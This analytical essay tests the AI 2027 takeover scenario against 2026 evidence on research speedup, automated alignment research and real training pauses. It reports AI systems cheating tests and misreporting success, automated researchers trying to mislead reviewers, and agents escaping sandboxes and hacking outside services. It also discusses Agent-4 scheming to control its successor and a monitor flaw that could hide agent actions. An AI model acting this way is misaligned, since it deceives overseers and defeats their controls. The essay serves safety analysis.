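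Outsiders cannot verify the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company for access.

If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic may be close to the scenario's schedule. In AI 2027, algorithms account for half of normal progress, so doubling overall progress would take a multiplier of 3 on algorithmic progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). OpenBrain reaches that multiplier in January 2027. The comparison is loose because METR's estimate is very rough and AI accounts for most, but not all, of the increase.

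Estimates of how much AI helps programmers vary more. In August, AI Futures Project collected several, expressed as coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. In Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, the figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though the earlier survey covered only some of the heaviest users. An earlier METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2.

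His simple forecast assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20, the level he expects from an automated coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. Starting from METR's uplift of 1.2 instead would give May 2029. Anthropic's survey figures, an uplift of 4 in April and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, would give January 2027, more than two years earlier than the METR-based date.

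In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. He found that real research tasks were messier than benchmark tasks, and that the longest ones AI could complete were much shorter. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 had projected. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable detail.

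METR and Naam could both be right, since they studied different companies and different kinds of task. AI may improve quickly on well-specified tests but slowly on work where success is hard to define. That would make a slower takeoff more likely, because a superhuman AI researcher has to do both kinds of task.

A doubling of pace also does not show that the gains are compounding, since a company could work twice as fast because of AI and stay at that speed for years. In the takeoff of AI 2027, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so the pace has to keep rising after it doubles. METR's report supports the view that AI is already speeding up AI research, but a single estimate of the pace cannot show whether it will keep rising.

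### Four combinations of speed and rivalry

Speed and rivalry can each shorten the time available to correct a mistake. Combining them gives four cases.

| | Close rival | No close rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | A short pause can lose the lead, and AI may escape human control within months | The company can afford to pause, but has only months to notice that it should |
| **Slow takeoff** | A short pause can still lose the lead, but falling behind costs less | The company has years to find and correct mistakes |

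Both endings of AI 2027 belong in the top left, so the slowdown ending cannot show whether the race ending goes badly because of rivalry, speed or their combination.

The later scenarios from the same team don't cover a slow takeoff with a close rival. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes the rivalry but not the speed. In *AI 2040* the two governments gain ten years by agreeing to stop racing, so speed and rivalry change together. The most useful addition would be a story in which AI advances slowly and DeepCent stays two months behind.

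Speed could cause a disaster even without a rival. Agent-4 redesigns itself as Agent-5 within about two months of entering service. A company with no competitors could stop at any time before then, but only if its leaders took the warning signs seriously.

The two causes also reinforce each other. OpenBrain automates its research partly to beat its competitors, so without them it might have chosen a slower takeoff. A fast takeoff makes a small lead more valuable. Lifland pointed out to Filan that AI abilities improve a great deal in two months at that speed. The leader might be able to buy chips from its competitors, because its better AI could put them to far more valuable use.

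### A takeoff five times slower

In the race ending, OpenBrain takes four months to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. Its two-month lead over DeepCent is half that time. If progress were five times slower and DeepCent stayed two months behind, the same step would take 20 months and the lead would be a tenth of that.

But the lead might not stay at two months. If DeepCent keeps up by stealing or copying OpenBrain's work, the lead may depend mostly on how long that takes. If DeepCent does its own research and also works five times more slowly, it would need ten months to make the same progress. The table compares these possibilities, assuming that OpenBrain stops for three months and DeepCent follows the same path.

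| | As in AI 2027 | Five times slower, two-month lead | Five times slower, ten-month lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence | 4 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| Lead as a share of that time | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenBrain's position after a three-month pause | 1 month behind | 1 month behind | 7 months ahead |
| Distance behind as a share of that time | 25% | 5% | None |

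In the second column, OpenBrain still loses its lead, but this is less dangerous because it would be only one month behind with most of the 20 months left. It could catch up, or the two governments could negotiate, before either company had superintelligence.

If the takeoff were five times faster, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence would take about 24 days. DeepCent would reach a superhuman AI researcher two months into the pause and superintelligence before OpenBrain restarted. Even a short pause could then determine which country got superintelligence first.

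The repair might take longer too. AI systems do much of the alignment research in the slowdown ending, and if they also worked five times more slowly, a three-month repair could take 15 months. Even a ten-month lead would then be too short. But people would still vet new experts, read reports and negotiate treaties at their usual speed. A slower takeoff gives them more time between advances in AI, which helps most if human work limits the repair.

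The real race also looks less close so far than the one in the scenario. In August 2026, AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put Chinese AI about seven months behind, and it saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026. A seven-month lag would be longer than the whole four-month period in AI 2027, but about a third of a 20-month one. The estimate is based on published benchmark results, so it may not hold for unreleased systems.

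### Relief or a longer race

Lifland considers slower takeoffs less pressing because people can act on them later. Accidents with weaker systems could persuade governments to regulate before stronger systems exist, and inspectors would have time to build the trust that is missing between America and China in December 2027. thezvi warns against relying on that time, and argues that a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence comes in 2027 or has no fallback if progress takes longer.

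A slower takeoff could also keep companies under pressure for years. With each new model, a company would have to decide again whether to delay while a rival was close behind, and one that resisted the pressure once might give in the third or fourth time. Spies would have more chances to steal a model, and new competitors would have time to enter the race.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects could compete. Suppose a fast takeoff involves a single decision, with a 50% chance that the company skips a repair it needs. In a slower takeoff it makes five such decisions, but waiting sets it back less, so the chance falls to 20% each time. The chance that it skips at least one repair is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, which is higher than in the fast takeoff.

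If people discover three-quarters of the skipped repairs in time to make them, the chance that at least one of the rest does lasting harm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If they discover none, the chance remains 67%, and the slower takeoff is more dangerous. Rivalry could make companies neglect alignment at either speed, but at the slower speed it would lead to disaster only if a company kept neglecting the problem for years or its AI hid the problem for that long.

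## Test the result: whether redirected AI labour could fix alignment that quickly

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain repairs its AI in about three months, from the vote in October 2027 to the aligned Safer-2 in January 2028. If such a repair would really take several years, moving AI labour from capabilities to alignment would not have saved OpenBrain in the time it had, though a slower takeoff might give it years.

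### How the training plan works

In *AI 2027*, the model becomes misaligned after alignment training has already worked. Pretraining on text teaches it to imitate many kinds of author, and alignment training then teaches it to play one role, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. OpenBrain next trains the model to complete long, difficult tasks, which gradually distorts that role. If slightly misleading answers score better, the model may come to treat convenient phrasing as honest. It may at first gather information and resources to help people, then start to pursue them for their own sake, because recalling the original reason uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way.

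Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets far more of this task training. Its graders are copies of Agent-3, which cannot follow its reasoning, and copies of Agent-4 itself. It ends up wanting to keep doing research and gain influence, and it understands that OpenBrain wants something else. Kokotajlo and Lifland present this as a guess, since researchers disagree about what goals such a system would develop.

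OpenBrain's repair starts with Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English that people can read. Researchers vary its training, study the effects and use what they learn to train Safer-2, which has the same architecture but the intended goals. Safer-2 then checks the much smarter Safer-3, whose reasoning people can't read, and each later system checks its successor.

Researchers can quickly check whether a training method has worked by reading Safer-1's reasoning. If the reasoning is mainly about pleasing graders, they can change the training and check again. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the system is doing. OpenBrain avoids rewarding reasoning for looking nice, but Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect this precaution will stop being enough once AI systems become superhuman researchers. They assume someone will have developed, or at least explored, stronger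 techniques by 2027.

They also assume that a system with readable reasoning can be good enough at research. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, an online essay from 2025, argues that such systems are unlikely even to become superhuman coders. OpenBrain would then need a new architecture that was more powerful but still readable, and nobody knows what that would be. The essay extrapolated from test scores that are now out of date, but the plan still depends on this assumption.

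Max Harms, who reviewed the scenario for MIRI, is unsure about the opposite assumption, that unreadable reasoning will work well by 2027. He points out that training it efficiently would take an algorithmic breakthrough. Without one, companies could keep readable reasoning and give up little speed.

From Safer-3 onwards, people rely on one AI system's account of another. If each new system has a 5% chance of a serious fault that its checker misses, the chance of at least one such fault over the three steps from Safer-1 to Safer-4 is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Over ten steps it is 40%. To keep the ten-step total at 5%, OpenBrain would have to reduce the risk at each step to about 0.5%.

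### Three months at twenty times the speed

Safer-1 has a progress multiplier of 20, so three months at that rate would yield 60 months, or five years, of ordinary algorithmic progress. But Safer-1 only reaches that multiplier around the end of October, and the team develops Safer-2 in roughly the last month of the three. That month yields 20 months of progress.

These figures apply to alignment only if AI speeds it up as much as it speeds up capabilities research. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of alignment work 20 times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual pace. By Amdahl's law, alignment research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

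1 / (*s*/20 + 1 − *s*)

| Share of alignment work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup | Ordinary progress in three months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 20 | 60 months |
| 95% | 10.3 | 31 months |
| 80% | 4.2 | 12.5 months |
| 50% | 1.9 | 6 months |

If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their own speed, OpenBrain gets about one year of alignment progress instead of five. Making the AI faster would hardly help, because even an infinitely fast system would raise the speedup only from 4.2 to 5. Hiring hundreds of researchers would help if they could divide the human work between them. They could easily divide up the logs of many experiments to read, but they couldn't easily divide the task of deciding whether all the evidence together justifies trusting Safer-2.

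### Why alignment results are harder to score

Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it, change the training and try again, but alignment researchers cannot safely use trial and error to find out whether a powerful system will do something harmful once people depend on it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue that this difference could make a plan like OpenBrain's fail even if none of the AI researchers is scheming. Their model of automated research draws partly on a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith on whether such research can be done safely.

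Some tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, while others are fuzzy and have no clear standard of success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but their judgement is systematically wrong on others, including many in alignment research. Alignment researchers have to rely on substitutes for what they care about, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what a good result implies about a much more capable system.

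AI researchers will make mistakes in this work, as people do, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some errors will also be unlike those people make. For example, an AI researcher might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Current models sometimes cheat or misreport their work when they can't do a task. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they don't know in advance whether an open research question can be answered.

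Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The probability is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%, or roughly 50 times as high. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same weights and training.

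Scientists usually correct such errors through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. The mistake did little harm in the meantime, but a company that wrongly concludes a superintelligent system is safe may not get the chance to correct itself.

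OpenBrain's plan partly addresses this problem. As long as people can read an AI system's thoughts, they get quick feedback on its goals as well as its behaviour, which makes alignment research more like capabilities research. They lose this advantage with Safer-3, because only another AI can follow its thoughts.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss methods, such as debate, that divide a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, two AI systems argue and a person rules on a single disputed point. They find that some of the smaller questions would still be hard to judge, and that current methods cannot properly combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

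### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

Some alignment problems already have good tests, and AI systems have made rapid progress on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce each of ten such failures in a small, openly available model. The failures included deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief), leaking private information and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

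Five copies worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. A copy would read earlier research, propose a method, write it up and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests and calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. It combined these figures using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the score on every test to get any credit. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would get zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. The team also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

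The copies never saw the test questions, and the team kept one further test completely hidden from them. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They usually reduced the failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations to provoke misbehaviour. When copies worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

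Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, and gave them up to eight hours each. The human ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the AI's best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The AI cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150. The comparison favours the AI, because people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the AI's result was the best of about 150 methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Human guidance did not seem to help the AI. In 30 runs that began with a person's idea, it did about as well as in 30 runs where it chose its own direction.

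For failures like these, AI labour can produce useful alignment results within a day. A company that kept all its AI researchers on capabilities because of a rival would lose safety improvements.

A smaller experiment came closer to OpenBrain's plan. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

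This is encouraging for a plan in which each system helps to align a stronger one. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, whereas the progress multiplier in the slowdown ending rises from 20 with Safer-1 to 200 with Safer-3. Sonnet 5 also chose training data to improve the model's Petri results, and the team used Petri to compare the finished models. The 65% may therefore overstate how close the model came to the released version in other respects.

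Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In AI 2027, a well-behaved model goes wrong during such training.

They also checked records of the AI's work, including its reasoning, for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the AI had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In the others, it had imitated the format of the tests in its training data, tried to mislead the automated reviewer, or both. None of these attempts became one of the team's reported methods.

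Readable reasoning, which OpenBrain's plan requires, was useful here, and Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often state bad intentions in their chains of thought. But the AI researchers in the experiment were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors recognised. Neither result shows that people could read the intentions of a system as capable as Agent-4.

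### Choosing the model that looks safe

Harms, MIRI's reviewer, approves of much of the Safer-1 design, including its readable reasoning and OpenBrain's decision not to train that reasoning directly. He objects on technical grounds to the search for Safer-2. If researchers try many training methods and keep the one whose model's reasoning looks right, they are selecting for a model that seems safe. Harms calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training an AI on the same signal used to catch it misbehaving.

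A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose a share *g* of the candidate models are aligned. Reviewers approve all of these, but also wrongly approve a share *e* of the misaligned ones. The share of approved models that are really aligned is

*g* / (*g* + *e* × (1 − *g*))

If 5% of candidates are aligned and reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the rest, only 51% of the approved models are aligned. If reviewers wrongly approve 1% of the rest, the figure is 84%. Testing ten times as many candidates gives OpenBrain more approved models, but the same proportion of them are misaligned.

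The researchers in AI 2027, however, learn why each method failed and use that knowledge to design the next, so they are not just choosing from a random collection. If this raises the share of aligned candidates from 5% to 50%, and reviewers still wrongly approve 5% of the rest, 95% of approved models are aligned. The plan could therefore work if the researchers correctly understand the failures. If they have only learned to produce reasoning that reviewers like, *e* will rise as well.

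The hidden test used by Chen and colleagues suggests that OpenBrain could reserve one check for the final candidate and not use it during the search. The interpretability techniques that the team recovers from Agent-4 might serve this purpose. But if OpenBrain kept rejecting final candidates until one passed, that check would become part of the search too.

Harms also expects any country that goes back to weaker models to lose its lead, and thinks probably only a global moratorium would work. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They also don't think extra time would remove the danger. In their later plan, governments would slow AI development together, but Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under that plan.

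### Doubts about Agent-4 and Agent-5

The race ending also depends on technical assumptions, including that Agent-4 would be misaligned. Companies may get better at alignment as their models improve, especially if they release new models often and each is only slightly more capable than the last. Faults would then tend to appear in weaker systems, where they do less damage. The experiments on the ten failures give this view some support.

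In AI 2027, later training can undo earlier success at alignment. Researchers could test this by taking a model that automated researchers have repaired, training it extensively on difficult tasks and repeating the audit. If the repairs lasted, Agent-4's misalignment would look less likely, at least for failures that people already know how to measure.

Another assumption is that Agent-4 could make Agent-5 loyal to it within about a month. In the online essay *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen puts the chance of this at 7.4%, and the chance that Agent-4 would believe it had succeeded at 21.3%. Without that belief, Agent-4 would have a reason to hold back work on its own replacement, and Gatlen gives a 58.2% chance that this would delay Agent-5 by at least three months. Together, the last two estimates imply about a 46% chance of such a delay ((1 − 0.213) × 0.582). Gatlen makes clear that the estimates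 are intuitive guesses.

A three-month delay would be longer than OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent and would give people more time to discover what Agent-4 was doing. But Agent-4 may have an easier task than OpenBrain's researchers. It designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later, while OpenBrain wants its systems to follow everything in the Spec.

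Harms likens Agent-4's approach to corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it and change its goals. He asks why the human researchers do not also concentrate on corrigibility. If a system that accepts correction is easier to build than one that follows the whole Spec, OpenBrain might have made faster progress by aiming for corrigibility first.

Gatlen's doubts also count against the slowdown ending. If hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 cannot align a successor in a month, a few hundred people with the slower Safer-1 seem unlikely to do it in three. The people do have some advantages, because they inherit Agent-4's discoveries about how AI systems work, and because Safer-2 has much the same design as Safer-1, whereas Agent-5 differs greatly from Agent-4. Still, someone who thinks alignment is very hard should doubt that either people or Agent-4 could solve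 it on this schedule.

### Whether people could defend themselves

A failure of alignment would be less final if a misaligned superintelligence could not easily defeat people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are today, even though medicine in the same story can cure most diseases by 2029.

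Buterin expects similar progress in protection against biological weapons. He estimates that better ventilation and air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease. He also thinks advanced AI will eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity, because developers could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. People could protect themselves against persuasion by using AI assistants that are loyal to them and warn them about manipulation.

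Buterin argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position might decide not to attack if it had a good chance of even partly failing. He doesn't claim that people would win a war against a superintelligence. His argument fails if the AI controls all local security forces, can disable every defence at once, or dominates public information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

The race ending fails at least two of these conditions. By 2030 Consensus-1, the shared successor to the American and Chinese systems, has captured governments and media, so people would be relying on the attacker to design their defences. Buterin's proposal needs other AI systems that are nearly as capable as the leader's and not under its control, so he opposes letting one company or country get far ahead. The slowdown ending does the opposite by giving OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power.

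Better defences would also help alignment research. If society could withstand a misaligned system, researchers would have time to learn from the failure and correct their mistakes. OpenBrain's alignment team believes it has only one chance with Safer-4, which would require its checks to be almost perfect.

### When more AI labour helps

More AI labour clearly helps when a reliable test can separate good results from bad ones. A company could assign thousands of AI researchers to known failures, keep some of the tests hidden and expect improvements without many more people. In this kind of work, a rival that persuades the company to keep its AI researchers on capabilities makes the company's systems less safe.

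Labour helps less when experiments are slow. A single copy of Opus 4.8 could fit at most 96 half-hour training runs into 48 hours. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked independently for days. If each experiment took five days, a copy working on one at a time could complete only 18 in three months. More chips would let OpenBrain run more experiments at once, but each result would still take five days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind capabilities because capabilities researchers get feedback more easily.

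Failures that nobody has thought of have no test to optimise. AI researchers can suggest new tests, but people have to decide whether those tests measure the right thing. If the same AI systems design the tests and the training methods, a mistake in a test can affect everything that follows from it.

Developers can still measure how good their checks are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest planting errors in research papers and counting how many the reviewers find. They also suggest giving AI systems research problems that people solved too recently for the systems to know the answers. If reviewers missed 20 of 100 planted errors, and half of all new results were sound, about 83% of the results they approved would be sound. If they missed only 5, the figure would rise to 95%. Doubling the amount of research would not change either percentage. These estimates may be too favourable, since people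 can only plant mistakes they already know how to make.

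## Compare with real decisions to slow down or continue

AI companies with close rivals have already had to choose between continuing and slowing down. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice, and Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks. Both companies had to decide how much time to give up for safety and how to use the people and computing power the slowdown freed, though neither faced a system like Agent-4.

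### Two promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to the promised share.

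This looks like the diversion that the claim about competition predicts, but OpenAI also needed chips for products that earned money, which a company without competitors would want to sell too. The promise was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI based it on the computing power it had secured by 2023. If the company's total then tripled, the same chips would make up less than 7% of it.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, and none would when the leading companies were level.

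### The pauses of 2026

The new policy did not stop Anthropic from slowing down voluntarily. It did so in November, although its rivals were close.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | What continued | Moved to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Its agents hacked another company, and its next model showed signs of dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work | Alignment and safety work had priority for new secure systems |
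| Anthropic, August | Followed the discovery that its models had hacked three organisations | Several weeks | Training outside the higher-risk environments | No figure given |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Tests of OpenAI's own defences | No figure given |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised safety concerns | No end date given | Training of frontier models resumed three days later | No figure given |
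| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company raised its safety standard | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Dozens of engineers, with over 100 more staff to follow |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked four unnamed services and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research datacentres wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

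OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

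The September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error and used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. Another AI model monitoring the training detected this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Early coverage, such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to agents probing government websites.

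During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them break out, move between machines and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. OpenAI also cut the models off from the internet and built a shutdown system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds.

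Eleven days were enough because OpenAI was repairing its containment, and it could test the new barriers by having agents attack them. OpenBrain has to change its AI's goals, which takes longer and is harder to test. Outside evaluators had not fully confirmed even OpenAI's repairs. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

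### How much of the lead they gave up

Anthropic's was the longest delay with a stated length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese developers rarely trail them by more than six to 12 months.

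On those figures, Anthropic's six-week delay is about 23% of a six-month lead over China, 12% of a 12-month lead over China, and 46% of a three-month lead over an American competitor. The delay therefore puts Anthropic at more risk of losing ground to other American companies than to China. OpenAI's 11 days are about 6% of a six-month lead. OpenBrain's repair takes three months, which is 150% of its two-month lead.

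Both companies accepted delays with rivals close behind, so competition does not make every slowdown impossible. But neither delay was as long as the company's probable lead over China. The percentages also overstate the time lost, because smaller experiments continued and can make up some of it.

Anthropic's investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after it listed on the stock market, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the decision.

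thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was less impressed. He argued that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, while its own safety practices remain "woefully inadequate". In his view the company sometimes accepts a cost to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and outsiders cannot always tell when circumstances have forced its hand.

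### Where the people and computing power went

Anthropic's staff moves are the clearest real example of research labour moving from capabilities to safety. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities joined the alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Together they number more than ten times OpenBrain's alignment team before the vote, though Anthropic has many more employees.

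The total includes people working on security. Anthropic says it fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, which protects its models from theft but doesn't improve the models' goals. Security can help alignment indirectly, because preventing a theft like DeepCent's protects the lead that gives a company time to work on alignment.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described OpenAI as shifting resources towards safety in August. OpenAI's own account gives no figures for the people or chips involved. OpenAI did explain that alignment and safety work would move to the new secure systems first, which mattered because the restrictions had interrupted that work too. Stopping capabilities research does not automatically make the idle chips and AI copies available for alignment, because alignment researchers also need to be able to run the models they study.

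OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is a different quantity from the 20% it promised in 2023. If the monitored models used 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take another 6%. Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving, but alignment researchers still have to find out why it did so and how to prevent it.

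Delaying a large training run frees chips as well as people. A company can use those chips for alignment experiments, smaller capabilities experiments or serving customers. Outsiders can't measure how much research labour a pause diverts to alignment unless they know how the company used its chips and the copies of its AI before and during the pause. A count of human staff leaves out most of the labour once AI systems do much of the research.

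### A wait before using a new model for research

One of Anthropic's new rules concerns the same kind of decision as the committee's vote. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, so that each model doesn't immediately speed up work on its successor. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.

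The progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the new model would raise the company's progress multiplier from 3 to 4, the company would lose 14 × (4 − 3) = 14 days of ordinary algorithmic progress by using the old model for another 14 days. When OpenBrain replaces Agent-3 with Agent-4, its multiplier rises from 25 to 50. It would therefore lose 14 × 25 = 350 days of progress, or almost a year, by waiting 14 days, and about six years by waiting 90 days.

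A wait therefore sets a company back least while AI adds little to the pace of research. Once the systems are powerful enough for the wait to matter most, a company with a close rival has a much stronger reason to shorten it. Fourteen days might also be too short. OpenBrain starts using Agent-4 in September 2027, and the alignment team's memo does not become public until October.

### Incidents and ambiguous signs

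Most of the real pauses followed something an AI system had demonstrably done, so executives could disagree only about how serious the incidents were. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

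The committee in AI 2027 has much less evidence. Agent-4 has not attacked anyone, and each warning sign could have an innocent explanation. A company's decision to stop after a break-in doesn't show that it would stop because of a strange test result.

OpenAI's August decision rested partly on weaker evidence. It had preliminary signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have a critical level of hacking ability, and it tightened its controls before it was sure. But a company can test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a computer, and it can't test in the same way whether the model is secretly working against it.

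OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest parallel to the memo, because the company's own researchers raised the concerns and it acted on them. But that decision halted a public release, while OpenBrain's committee has to decide about internal use. A company can keep a model from customers and still use it for research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

Anthropic's November delay shows that a company can slow down without a new incident to prompt it. But the delay followed a summer of break-ins, including Anthropic's own, and METR's finding that development at the company had become about twice as fast. These events may have convinced Anthropic's leaders that the danger was real. AI 2027 has no comparable series of public accidents before the vote, so its committee has to decide with less experience of what can go wrong.

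### The argument from China in government

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. The company leaders in AI 2027 make the same argument, although Vance presented it as an open question.

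President Trump was more definite in September 2026, when he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that America would stay ahead of China (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In 2024, an official commission had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

Rendall and colleagues think this approach could create the race it is meant to win. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and that an American sprint could change that. Racing would also bring three dangers: China might overtake the United States, fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, or both countries might lose control of their AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third would harm even the winner.

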